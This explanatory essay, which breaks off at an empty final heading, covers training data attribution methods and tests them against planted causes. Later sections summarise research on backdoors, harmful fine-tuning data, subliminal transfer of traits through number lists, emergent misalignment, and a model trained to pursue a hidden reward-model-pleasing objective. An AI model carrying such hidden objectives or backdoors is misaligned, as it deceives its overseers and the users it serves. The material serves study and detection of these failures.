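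Some people may call a behaviour "primitive" only to mean that the data and the recipe left it open. That claim is reasonable if they say what the behaviour is primitive relative to. It needs to be made separately for each behaviour, because in the Greek model the data and the recipe settled the language of the reasoning but left the rate of "unknown" open.

The seed can also be a temporary label for a cause that also applies to other training runs. The company could keep the starting parameters fixed and vary only the order of the data. It might find that the models favour the first name whenever the 2,000 unbalanced examples come near the end of training. It could test this by moving those examples in new runs. If the result held, the late position of the examples would replace "seed 7" as the explanation. The BERT clusters provide part of such an explanation. Knowing that a model belongs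 to the cluster that ignores grammar helps predict its answers to many new sentences, while knowing its seed number does not. It is still not known why a given seed leads to that cluster.

### Different results from the same seed

Two training runs can diverge even when developers fix every seed. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

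The processors used for training carry out many additions in parallel, and in some operations the order in which they combine partial sums varies slightly from run to run. The real rounding errors are far smaller than in the example, but training can amplify the small differences they cause. Developers can often force a fixed order, but this usually slows training.

This limits what the seed can explain. The company could train with seed 7 another 20 times on the same machines. If all 20 models favour the first name, the seed determines the leaning on that hardware. If they split 12 to 8, as the models with different seeds did, the seed makes no difference to the leaning, and anyone who compared one run with seed 7 to one with seed 8 would have mistaken an effect of rounding for an effect of the seed. The leaning would still have a cause, the order in which certain numbers were added, which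 depends on physical details such as processor timing. But training systems do not normally record that order, so the company could not recover the cause afterwards.

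## How the influence of training examples is defined and estimated

Retraining on balanced examples is a practical test because the company already suspects its 2,000 comparisons of job applicants. If it had no such suspicion, it would have to search all the training data, and retraining the model to test each possible source would be too expensive. Training data attribution methods estimate how much each example contributed to a behaviour without retraining the model. Their results are easy to misread because different methods often estimate different quantities.

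### Removing an example and training again

The most direct way to define an example's influence is leave-one-out, which compares the behavior of a model trained on all the data with that of a model trained in the same way without that example. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that this takes one extra training run per example. For a million examples at an hour per run, that is about 114 years of computing.

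With a very simple model, we can do the retraining by hand. Suppose the model has a single parameter, θ, which is the number it predicts in every case. Training on the numbers 2, 4 and 9 sets θ to the value with the smallest average squared error, which is their mean, 5. Without the 9, θ is the mean of 2 and 4, which is 3, so removing the 9 changes the prediction by −2.

### The influence function

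An influence function estimates this change from the trained model alone. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. We imagine reducing an example's weight gradually instead of removing the example at once. In an average over N examples, each has a weight of 1/N. Let ε be the weight we take away from one example, so that ε = 0 changes nothing and ε = 1/N removes the example completely. We calculate how fast the best parameters start to move as ε rises from zero, and assume they keep moving at that rate.

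The trained parameters minimize the total error, so the gradients of all the examples' errors add up to zero there. If we define the error as half the squared difference (the half simplifies the arithmetic and doesn't move the minimum), an example's gradient is θ minus its number. At θ = 5, the three gradients are 3, 1 and −4. When we reduce the weight of the 9, the sum becomes positive, and the prediction falls until the sum is zero again.

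How far the parameters move depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the gradients change along the way. This gives the estimate:

change in parameters ≈ (1/N) × H⁻¹ × g

Here g is the gradient of the removed example, with one entry per parameter. H is the Hessian, a table of curvatures with a row and a column for every parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the average gradient for one parameter changes as another parameter changes. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, converts an imbalance in the gradients into the parameter change that corrects it. The factor 1/N is the weight of the removed example in the average.

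In the example, H is 1 because the gradient rises by 1 whenever θ rises by 1. The estimated change is (1/3) × 1 × (5 − 9) = −4/3, so the formula predicts that the model will output 3.67 without the 9. Retraining without the 9 gives 3.

The estimate is too small because it assumes that the prediction changes at a constant rate as the example loses weight. The exact change is −4ε / (1 − ε), which at first falls at a rate of 4 per unit of weight, the rate that the formula uses throughout. When ε reaches 1/3, the formula gives −4/3, but the exact change is −4/3 divided by 2/3, or −2. The divisor appears because removing an example also removes its share of the curvature, while the formula still uses the curvature of all three numbers.

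With more data, each example contributes a smaller share of the curvature, so the gap shrinks. Among 1,000 numbers with a mean of 5, removing a 9 changes the mean by −0.004004, and the formula gives −0.004. More generally, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, put the error on the order of ε². If the removed weight is ten times smaller, the effect is therefore about ten times smaller and the error about a hundred times smaller.

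The gap between the estimated and actual change can grow again when we remove many examples together. Removing both the 4 and the 9 leaves only the 2, which changes the average by −3. The formula gives +1/3 for the 4 and −4/3 for the 9, which add up to only −1. An estimate for the company's 2,000 examples would therefore be more reliable if they were a small part of the training data.

To estimate a change in behaviour, we multiply the change in the parameters by the gradient of the behaviour, ∇m, which measures how much the behaviour changes as each parameter moves:

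change in behaviour ≈ (1/N) × ∇m · H⁻¹g

The same formula covers other changes to the data. To estimate the effect of swapping the two applicants in one training example, the company can replace g with the old version's gradient minus the new version's.

### Curvature in a model with billions of parameters

The derivation assumes that training has found a unique minimum, but neural networks have many minima, and developers often stop training before the model reaches one. Some of the curvatures may then be zero or negative, and the inverse of H may not exist. Researchers therefore usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant λ to its diagonal entries. This addition, called damping, stabilizes the calculation but changes the result. With λ = 1 in the three-number example, the estimate shrinks from −4/3 to −2/3,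 as it would if there were a penalty for moving the prediction away from its old value.

The size of the table is a more basic obstacle, since a model with 52 billion parameters would need about 2.7 × 10^21 entries. One procedure, LiSSA, avoids writing out the table. It starts from a rough answer and improves it repeatedly, and each round takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Zhu and Cangelosi note that it often takes thousands of rounds.

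EK-FAC reduces the computation by approximating each layer's table separately. It builds the table from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full table would have 10^12 entries, but the two small tables have only a million each. EK-FAC then measures the curvature again along the main directions of the combined table and corrects the table accordingly. Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to apply influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

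Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA for large models. But their analysis assumes that EK-FAC gets all the directions of curvature right and errs only in the amounts. Their analysis also leaves out the interactions between layers that EK-FAC ignores.

Other methods need less computation or relax the assumptions. TRAK, also from 2023, compresses the gradients and uses a small number of trained models. DataInf uses a simpler formula for models fine-tuned with LoRA. SOURCE, from 2024, combines influence functions with a calculation that follows the training run.

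### Following the training run

Unrolled differentiation doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum. It goes through the steps that the optimiser took and calculates how each would have changed if the example had carried slightly less weight. Let r be the response, which is how much the current parameters would differ per unit of weight removed. If every step uses all the data and has learning rate η, the response changes as follows:

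new r = old r − η × (H × old r − g)

The term with H carries forward the difference that earlier steps have made. Near a minimum, the curvature gradually reduces this difference. The term with g adds the effect of giving the example less weight at this step. Both H and g change during training, so we have to keep recomputing them.

Suppose the three-number model starts at 0 and takes a single step with a learning rate of 0.5. The average gradient is −5, so the prediction moves to 2.5. If we leave the 9 out of the sum of gradients and change nothing else, the prediction moves only to 1, so removing the 9 changes the prediction by −1.5. The influence function, applied to the model at 2.5, gives (2.5 − 9)/3, or about −2.17, because it assumes the model is at a minimum, which it hasn't reached. Unrolled differentiation gives −1.5, which is exact for a single step.

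Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that unrolled differentiation tends to work better than influence functions in experiments but takes more computation. They also prove that if the learning rate falls in a suitable way and the run settles into a minimum, the unrolled response approaches the influence function, except for movements in directions where the average error is flat. The correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90 percent late in training in a small model that predicts the strength of concrete. The proof justifies influence functions in deep learning better than the original argument did, because it doesn't require the network to have only one minimum, though it still requires a run long enough to settle.

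Trajectory methods take a shortcut. The best known is TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020. At each of several checkpoints, it multiplies the training example's gradient by the gradient of the error on a test case, and then adds up the results:

score = Σ_c η_c × (g_train,c · g_test,c)

Here c is a checkpoint and η_c is the learning rate at that checkpoint. If the product of the two gradients is positive, a step that reduces the error on the training example also reduces it on the test case.

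Unlike unrolled differentiation, TracIn ignores how later training changes the effect of an earlier step. If we apply the same shortcut to the three-number model and add up 100 steps, leaving out the 9 appears to change the prediction by about −68, when it would really change by only −2. The sum keeps growing because it counts every step in full, while in the actual run each step largely corrects the one before. TracIn's scores can still be useful for ranking examples, but not for measuring how much a prediction would change.

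### Different questions behind the same word

When two methods rank the same examples differently, researchers often blame approximation error. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that the methods may be estimating different quantities. According to them, influence has a definite value only after we specify which behaviour we measure, what we do to the example, and how training responds. The main methods differ in these choices:

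| Method | Behaviour measured | Change to the example | How training responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Any chosen behaviour | Remove it | Train again |
| Influence functions | Error on a test case | Change its weight very slightly | Move to the nearby new minimum |
| Trajectory methods | Error on a test case | Give it more weight | Add up effects at saved checkpoints |
| Gradient similarity | Error on a test case | Give it more weight | Take one more step |

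To separate these differences from approximation error, Li and colleagues used a simple classifier of clothing images. Its training loss has a unique minimum, so they could calculate the quantities accurately. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Changing only the behaviour made a large difference, with a tau of 0.41 between the rankings by error on a test image and by the raw score of the correct label. Changing only how training responds made an even larger difference. The rankings for a single further step and for a move to the new minimum had a tau of 0.04, so an example's position in one barely predicted its position in the other. Removing an example and giving it more weight produced similar rankings when the added weight was tiny (tau of 0.98), but less similar ones when it was larger (tau of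 0.77).

Even in the three-number model, the measured influence of an example can depend on a small detail of the retraining. Leaving the 9 out of the model's single training step changed the prediction by −1.5 because we still divided the sum of the gradients by three. If we divide by two, since only two numbers remain, the prediction moves to 1.5 and the change is −1. Both answers are exact, and after full training the choice makes no difference because the minimum is the same either way.

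The company should therefore decide what to measure before it looks for the examples behind its model's leaning. The difference between the scores of the tokens "First" and "Second" is a better measure than the raw score of "First", because it captures the contrast that the recruiter asked about. With the raw score, an example that raises both scores equally would look influential, although it doesn't affect which applicant the model favours. The company should also average over both orders of each pair of CVs, or it may find examples that favour a particular applicant instead of a position.

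The choice of what to measure matters in language models too. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions with planted wrong answers and wrong explanations. Examples with wrong answers were easier to find by measuring the score of the answer, and those with wrong explanations by measuring the error on the explanation.

Conflicting rankings are therefore not evidence that nothing in the data explains a model's behaviour. An example can strongly affect the next training step but have very little effect on the final minimum. The approximations also have errors, but we can judge these only against an exact result for the same question. Li and colleagues found that the errors grew with the size of the change to the example or of the step. They also grow when we remove a third of the data in the three-number model.

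### Examples that change the spread of results

Leave-one-out assumes that training on the same data gives the same model. The experiments with repeated training showed that it often doesn't, so the difference between one run with an example and one run without it may come from the random seed.

The effect of one example is usually tiny compared with this variation. Suppose the company balances the order by swapping 700 of its comparisons, and this reduces the model's rate of naming the first applicant from 90 to 50 percent. If each swap contributes equally, it lowers the rate by about 0.06 percentage points. If the rate also varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, the company would need about 120,000 runs with a single swap and 120,000 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting its effect.

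Earlier studies found that influence functions predicted leave-one-out retraining poorly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that poor agreement with individual retraining runs should be expected when training is noisy, even if the method correctly predicts how the distribution of results will change. They propose attributing changes in this distribution to training examples. To do this, we train several models on the full data, use an influence function or unrolled differentiation to estimate how each would change without a given example, and compare the original results with the estimated ones. We can compare averages, spreads, or whole distributions.

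These comparisons can identify different examples as influential. In a task where small models learned a curve from a few points, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one point changed the average prediction most. Removing another point shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. They also used influence functions to find images of handwritten digits whose removal would reduce the variation between runs with little effect on the average. Retraining without those images confirmed this.

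This matters for behaviour that depends on the seed. Suppose that half the company's training runs produce models that name the first applicant in 90 percent of trials, and the other half produce models that do so in 30 percent. Without a certain set of 50 training examples, every run would produce a model that does so in 60 percent. The average is 60 percent either way, so a measure of influence that averages over runs would be zero. But the runs differ only because of these examples. An investigator who looked only at the average might attribute a particular model's leaning to the seed alone and miss a cause in the data.

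The distributional approach predicts how models trained on certain data tend to behave, but the recruiter may want to know why this one model behaves as it does. The demonstrations also use very small networks, and nobody can collect a distribution of training runs for a leading language model.

### Scores that depend on the order of the data

Attribution scores can change from one training run to the next. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the positions of two images of the digit 1 in the training order. The first of them had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn each selected noticeably different sets of influential examples across several random seeds.

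Some of this variation may be real. An image seen early in training can affect the network differently than it would a little later, because the parameters will have changed. If so, both scores could be correct for their own runs. But a developer who deletes the high-scoring examples and retrains will have a new run, in which other examples may matter.

Averaging an example's influence over many training runs doesn't settle whether to delete it. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful examples. Removing the first always improves accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second improves it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average gain is 0.1 points in both cases. A developer who can train only once should remove the first, because the gain is certain, but one who trains 20 models and keeps the best should remove the second, because the chance that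 at least one run gains 1 point is about 88 percent.

Panda and colleagues propose measuring an example's influence by how easily someone could tell from the results of training whether the example was in the training data. Their score, μ, is the distance between the centres of two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, for which it is equally easy to tell which curve a single value came from. At μ = 0, the results are no help in guessing whether the example was included. At μ = 2, the best guess from a single result is right about 84 percent of the time. They prove that the results of training approach this bell-curve case when training consists of many small, similar steps, so a single number is enough to rank the examples.

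Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, but the f-INE algorithm estimates it from one. At many points during training, it compares the gradient of a test case with the gradients of two random batches, one that includes the training example and one that doesn't. The more clearly the two sets of comparisons differ, the higher the score. When Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds, f-INE's scores varied 64 percent less than those of LESS, a version of TracIn for language models.

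More stable scores are useful but not necessarily more accurate, since a method that gave every example the same score would be perfectly stable. The algorithm also differs from the definition, which compares models trained with and without the example. In f-INE, the model trains on the full data throughout, and only the batches used for the comparison leave the example out, so the "without" measurements come from a model that has already learned from the example.

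### When the model produces its own training data

All these methods assume that the rest of the data would stay the same if we changed one example. This is true of pretraining on a fixed collection of text, but not of reinforcement learning, where a reward for one answer changes the parameters and therefore the model's later answers, which it is then trained on.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to ask what would have happened without a particular training event. We can replay the recorded data, so that the model skips one update but learns from the same later answers. Or we can let the changed model generate new answers from that point on.

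Suppose a screening model names the first applicant half the time, and raters reward whichever choice it makes. Each reward makes the same choice 10 percentage points more likely. In the first round, the model names the first applicant, and its rate of doing so rises to 60 percent. In the second round, it has a 60 percent chance of naming the first applicant, which raises the rate to 70 percent, and a 40 percent chance of naming the second, which lowers it to 50 percent. On average, the rate after the second round is 62 percent.

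Now suppose the model doesn't learn from the first reward. If we replay the recorded second answer, the final rate is 10 points lower, whichever answer that was. If the model instead gives a new second answer, the rate starts at 50 percent, is equally likely to rise or fall, and ends at 50 percent on average. By this measure, the first reward raised the final rate by 12 points on average, 2 more than in the replay. The extra 2 points come from the data, because the reward also made the model more likely to name the first applicant again and earn another reward. Over many rounds, such an effect could turn a slight initial leaning into a strong one.

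Rege shows that, in general, the full effect of a small change to a training event equals its average effect in replay plus a correction for the change in later data. Rege also proves that replays alone can't determine this correction, by constructing environments that give the same result in every possible replay but respond differently when the learner changes.

Replay sometimes gets even the direction of the effect wrong. Rege proves that this can happen with a learner that chooses twice between two options, and attributes it to a choice that earns nothing and so pushes the learner towards the better option. But under the update rule in Rege's example, a reward of zero leaves the learner unchanged. The error may instead arise because the rule makes larger adjustments when a rarely chosen option earns a reward. An early reward for option A makes A less rare, so later adjustments in its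 favour are smaller, and a replay may then suggest that the early reward made the learner less likely to choose A. When the learner chooses anew, however, the early reward also makes it choose A more often, which can more than offset the smaller adjustments.

The difference between the two answers is small when the learning rate is low and no option is close to certain. Rege also describes a compromise in which the changed model generates new data for a limited number of rounds and then learns from data generated as in the original run. This is less accurate than letting it generate all the later data, but Rege derives a limit on the error.

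Investigators can sometimes recover the full effect from recorded data without running the model again. This works if the model influences later data only through its own choices, and if they know how likely it was to make each choice. They can give more weight to recorded sequences that the changed model would have produced more often than the original model. The original model must have had some chance of producing every sequence that the changed model could produce, because weighting can't make up for sequences that could never have been recorded.

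Post-training can meet these conditions if the prompts come from a fixed list and a fixed rule assigns the rewards, because developers can calculate the probability of any answer from the parameters. But the weights multiply over all the later answers, so in a long training run a few recorded sequences could dominate the estimate. The conditions can also hold if users adapt their prompts to the model's answers, or if developers retrain the system that assigns the rewards on those answers, as long as the answers are recorded. They fail if later prompts or rewards depend on the model's parameters in some other, unknown way, for example if developers choose new prompts after testing the current model and don't record the tests. Rege's results are mathematical and concern simple learners, so we can't tell from them how large the correction is for a real language model.

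## Testing attribution methods against causes that are known

Attribution methods rank training examples for any behaviour, even when the top-ranked examples did not contribute to it. To check a ranking, researchers need a behaviour whose cause they already know, which they usually create by planting the cause in the training data. The company could add 50 training examples in which applicants who mention sailing are selected, confirm that the retrained screening model favours such applicants, and see whether an attribution method ranks those 50 near the top.

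The test also needs a simple method for comparison. If a search for the word "sailing" finds the same 50 examples, the attribution method has added nothing.

### Simple methods often do as well

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with simpler ones on three tasks: finding unsafe training examples, tracing facts to documents, and choosing useful training data. The simpler methods included word search and representation similarity, which compares the activations two texts produce inside the model.

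For the first task, they mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into about 10,000 ordinary conversations and confirmed that models trained on the mixture behaved less safely. In a harder version, the ordinary data also contained safe refusals of harmful requests. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above all the others, and a random order would score about 0.01 or less:

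| Method | Without safe refusals | With safe refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS (gradient-based) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The refusals share their topic and wording with the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour, and both kinds of similarity method often confused the two. The refusals hardly affected WildGuard's results, even though it ignores the model and judges only whether a text is harmful. It can therefore find a cause only if the cause itself looks harmful. The attribution scores were still useful, since retraining without the 30 examples LESS ranked highest made models safer.

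For the second task, Jiao and colleagues changed names in the supporting documents, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that shared words would no longer identify the source. With the model Pythia-1B, LESS placed 50 percent of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 38 percent for representation similarity and 31 percent for word search. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution consistently beats the simpler methods on this task. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B don't fit that claim, because gradient similarity and representation similarity both found 63 percent and LESS found 49 percent.

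The third task measures whether a model improves after training on the selected data, and has no known cause to find. The differences between selection methods were small. At the later of two pretraining checkpoints, the average score on seven tests was 49.8 with random data and 50.3 with data chosen by gradient similarity, which took 11 times as much computation. Data chosen by word search also gave 50.3, and data chosen by a classifier that rates how educational a text is gave 50.6.

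### Why influence functions missed planted examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found a much larger gap. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful examples and 230 ordinary ones. This model complied with about 90 percent of harmful requests, while a model trained only on ordinary examples complied with less than 1 percent, so the 20 examples as a group caused the change. Representation similarity ranked one of the 20 highest for 97.7 percent of the harmful answers. Three gradient-based methods, including two versions of influence functions, did so for between 0.1 and 7.3 percent. Picking an example at random would succeed 8 percent of the time.

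Representation similarity was less accurate further down its ranking. With another model, Mistral 7B, the top-ranked example was harmful in 96 percent of cases, but only 16 percent of the top 20 were harmful. These results would alert a developer to the problem but wouldn't be enough to remove it.

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure of influence functions. One concerns the damping constant λ, which researchers add to the curvature table H. If H has few independent directions of curvature, they argue, the inverse is close to a constant:

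(H + λI)⁻¹ ≈ I / λ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every gradient unchanged. The curvature correction then has almost no effect, so the method just compares gradients. Their results fit this, because one influence-function method scored almost the same as the comparison of raw gradients. But the argument also requires the curvatures to be small compared with λ. In a direction with curvature 10 and a λ of 0.1, the correct factor is about 0.1, while the approximation gives 10.

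Another reason is that influence functions assume the model has settled into a minimum, and fine-tuning may not reach one. When Li and colleagues repeated the influence calculation at successive checkpoints, its accuracy was poor and unstable, while representation similarity did well throughout.

The third reason, which they consider the most fundamental, is that a change in parameters need not match a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful examples and on ordinary ones moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful examples made the model comply. This is a weak objection to influence functions because they use the direction of the movement as well as its size, so they can predict very different effects for two movements of equal length.

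A method's accuracy also depends on what kind of example researchers plant. *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, by the same group (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), tested methods on harmful examples and on backdoors, in which a trigger phrase in the prompt sets off the unwanted behaviour. With Llama 2 7B, 90 percent of the top ten examples that LESS chose were correct for harmful data, but only 12 percent were correct for backdoors. The paper's new method, which combines the activations for a prompt with the gradient of those activations, scored almost 100 percent on both. Planted examples of one kind share a theme or phrase, which makes them unusually easy to find by comparing activations.

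### Supporting an answer and causing it

A document can support an answer without having caused it. If ten training documents say that a town's clock tower is blue, all ten support the answer "blue", but removing any one of them probably wouldn't change the model's answer.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested how well methods find supporting documents in *DataDignity*. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, contains 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about invented people, places and things. They trained nine open models further on these articles. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have learned them anywhere else. They also wrote paraphrases, which keep an article's facts, and "anti-documents", which keep its topic, names and style but omit or alter the facts needed to answer the test questions. A method succeeds if its top ten results include the article or a version that keeps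 its facts.

The best of 11 text-search methods succeeded in 37.3 percent of cases on average, and a ranking model that the researchers trained for this task succeeded in 52.2 percent. The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods succeeded in 55.7 and 77.2 percent of cases when the question was plain, but in only 12.0 and 17.7 percent when it was indirect. The ranking model had also learned from thousands of answers whose sources the researchers already knew, an advantage that an investigator of a natural behaviour would lack.

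Li and colleagues warn that a high rank does not prove that a document caused an answer. FakeWiki cannot provide that proof, because the models trained on several versions of each article and any version with the right facts counts as correct. The model may have learned the fact from one version or from all of them together. A document that supports the answer is enough for a publisher who wants to know where a reader can check it, but the recruiter who asks why the screening model favours the first name needs to know what caused the preference.

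### From an odd response to a pattern in the data

Developers assemble post-training data from many smaller datasets, each made for its own purpose. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for habits that models pick up from accidental patterns in such mixtures. Nobody had planted these patterns for a test, but the researchers could retrain models to check whether the patterns caused the habits.

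They studied Tülu 3, an assistant whose developer, Ai2, has published its training data. Their tool, TURF, starts with a language model that writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code". It then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups of similar meaning. Given an odd response, TURF works as follows:

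1. A language model describes the response without knowing what is wrong with it, and another picks out the descriptions that account for the problem.
2. TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data.
3. It counts which groups of prompt descriptions occur together with those responses.
4. It names as the trigger whichever feature of the odd prompt belongs to the group with the highest count.

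Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate language. TURF found a strong association between this code and formal vocabulary. The formal vocabulary group turned up 831 times out of 1,000, compared with less than once for an average group. The word "elucidate", for example, occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85 percent of these uses are in a single coding dataset.

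A high count shows that a feature and a behaviour occur together in the data, but not that training on the data caused the model to connect them. Murray and colleagues tested two such connections by retraining. In one case, Tülu 3 denied true facts. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not invented it. The training data include about 250 questions of the same form with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, paired with answers that reject the premise. Models trained with fewer of these examples denied true facts less often, as did models also trained on questions of this form with true premises. All the models still rejected more than 90 percent of false claims.

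The other case was the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 added to its answers to two-part mathematics questions. More than 100,000 training examples contain this pattern. When the researchers deleted the phrase from the data and retrained the model, it never used the phrase, so pretraining alone was not enough to cause the behavior.

These are good contrastive explanations of natural quirks, and they make it less plausible that such odd habits are primitive. But they cover only training on example answers. Murray and colleagues found that later reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others in ways they could not predict. They also found similar oddities in leading commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, answered that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They could not trace the oddities in these models because they did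 not have the training data.

### Rewarded answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the examples to trace are the model's own answers, called rollouts. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a cause by teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model to respond to the invented word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten example answers created an initial association. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, some answers containing "QZXBT" received a bonus.

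Retraining confirmed the cause in an earlier, closely matched experiment. Removing the answers that had earned a bonus reduced the model's use of the word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect in any run.

Attribution methods found the bonus answers about as well as a ranking that ignored the behaviour. Of the answers the methods ranked highest, about 40 percent had earned a bonus, compared with the 9 percent expected by chance. Nautiyal got 39 to 42 percent by ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients alone.

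The explanation lies in the training method, GRPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt, here four, and GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly the optimiser encourages that answer:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of the four answers earns a bonus of 8 and the others earn nothing, its advantage is (8 − 2) / 3.5, or about 1.7. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bonuses make rewards unequal, so steps with bonuses tend to have large gradients, whatever the bonus is for. The attribution methods mostly detected which steps changed the model at all. Among those steps, they did no better than chance, partly because Nautiyal had recorded only one combined gradient per step.

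Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each answer, using new answers from a checkpoint because the training logs did not contain the originals. A method's score was how often it ranked an answer with "QZXBT" above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. After a correction for fluency, the scores were 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three runs that differed only in seed. On another set of answers from the second run's checkpoint, the score was 0.53, which is compatible with guessing. An investigator with only one run could therefore have concluded either that the method works or that it doesn't.

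One promising result was that the gradient for the word "QZXBT" alone pointed in a direction related to the behaviour in all three runs, provided the researcher defined the behaviour from real answers rather than an artificial one. In the gradient for a whole answer, the other words obscure this signal.

Nautiyal tested only one small model and one planted word, so attribution may work better with other methods or on larger models. Even so, the experiment shows that attribution can fail to reliably locate a cause that retraining can demonstrate.

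### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

In the cases so far, somebody who read the right training examples could see the connection. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where reading the examples does not help. A "teacher" model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those sequences comes to prefer owls too. Willison (2025, *Subliminal Learning*) describes the paper's illustration, in which the teacher continues the list 693, 738, 556 with 347 and 982. Before training on such lists, GPT-4.1 names the dolphin as its favourite animal, and afterwards it names the owl. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Nature, 2026), reports that broadly harmful behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

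The effect occurs only when teacher and student start from the same base model. A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how that is possible. Both start at 0. The model's liking for owls is a, and the number it writes is a + b. Training a copy to like owls raises its a to 1, so this teacher now writes 1 instead of 0. A student starts from the original model and is trained only to write 1. Since a and b affect the number equally, gradient descent raises both to 0.5, which increases the student's liking for owls even though its training data contained only the number 1.

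A different base model also writes a + b, but its liking for owls is a − b. The same training example raises both parameters to 0.5 and leaves that liking at 0.

The toy result reflects something more general. Let δ be the difference between the teacher's parameters and the shared starting point, and let J be the gradient of the number with respect to the parameters. If δ is small, the number differs by about J · δ, and the student's first training step is

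step = η × (J · δ) × J

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying this step by δ gives η × (J · δ)², which cannot be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher or sideways, but not away, whatever the subject of the training data. This calculation doesn't establish that large models pass on preferences by the same route. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the mechanism is still unclear, and the traits in the study, such as favourite animals, are simple ones.

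The data are nevertheless the cause, because numbers from a teacher without the preference would not have produced it. A reader can't see this in the numbers, since nothing about 347 and 982 means "owl". One particular base model's parameters link its numbers to its preferences, so the same list would have no such effect on an unrelated model. A statistician might notice that the owl teacher's numbers differ slightly from another teacher's, but could not tell from the lists that the difference concerns owls. For the same reason, *Subliminal Learning* warns that filtering the data may not remove the signal.

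Text search would fail here, and so would TURF, which depends on descriptions of what a text contains. Influence functions could succeed in principle because they use the model's parameters, but each of thousands of lists may contribute only slightly to the effect. The most useful evidence would be a record of which model wrote the data. If the company had used another model to write its sample comparisons, it could replace them with comparisons from a different source, retrain, and see whether the leaning disappears.

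### Harmful answers from flawed code

In emergent misalignment, the training data are readable but concern something quite different from the behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes praised the idea of AI ruling over humans. These answers largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the context of the request as well as the code.

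The comparison identifies the dataset as a cause, but it is harder to say which examples matter most or why they have this effect. Nautiyal describes an attempt by Clemens Vetter and colleagues, who linked emergent misalignment to documents that activate "persona features", patterns inside the model associated with a type of character. They found a correlation but did not show that removing those documents would prevent the behaviour. A search for harmful text would also miss some causes. In work by Magnus Jørgenvåg and colleagues, which Nautiyal cites, reinforcement learning amplified emergent misalignment even though the rewards looked harmless.

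### Audits of a planted objective

Investigators have a broader task in an audit, because they do not know what behaviour to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an audit in 2025 on a model they had trained, whose hidden objective Lindsey and colleagues later examined. The model was trained to give answers that would be rated highly by a reward model, the system that scores answers during reinforcement learning, even when users wanted something else. The training documents described a long list of the reward model's supposed biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate.

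Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model. Three could examine its parameters and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, did not. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams is a small sample. The successful teams also had both kinds of access, so we can't tell how well a team would do with only the data or only the parameters.

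The data also made the task easier. The planted documents described the reward model's biases in plain English, so anyone who suspected such biases could find the documents with a text search. A model that acquired a similar objective through ordinary reinforcement learning might have no such documents in its training data.

### From planted causes to natural ones

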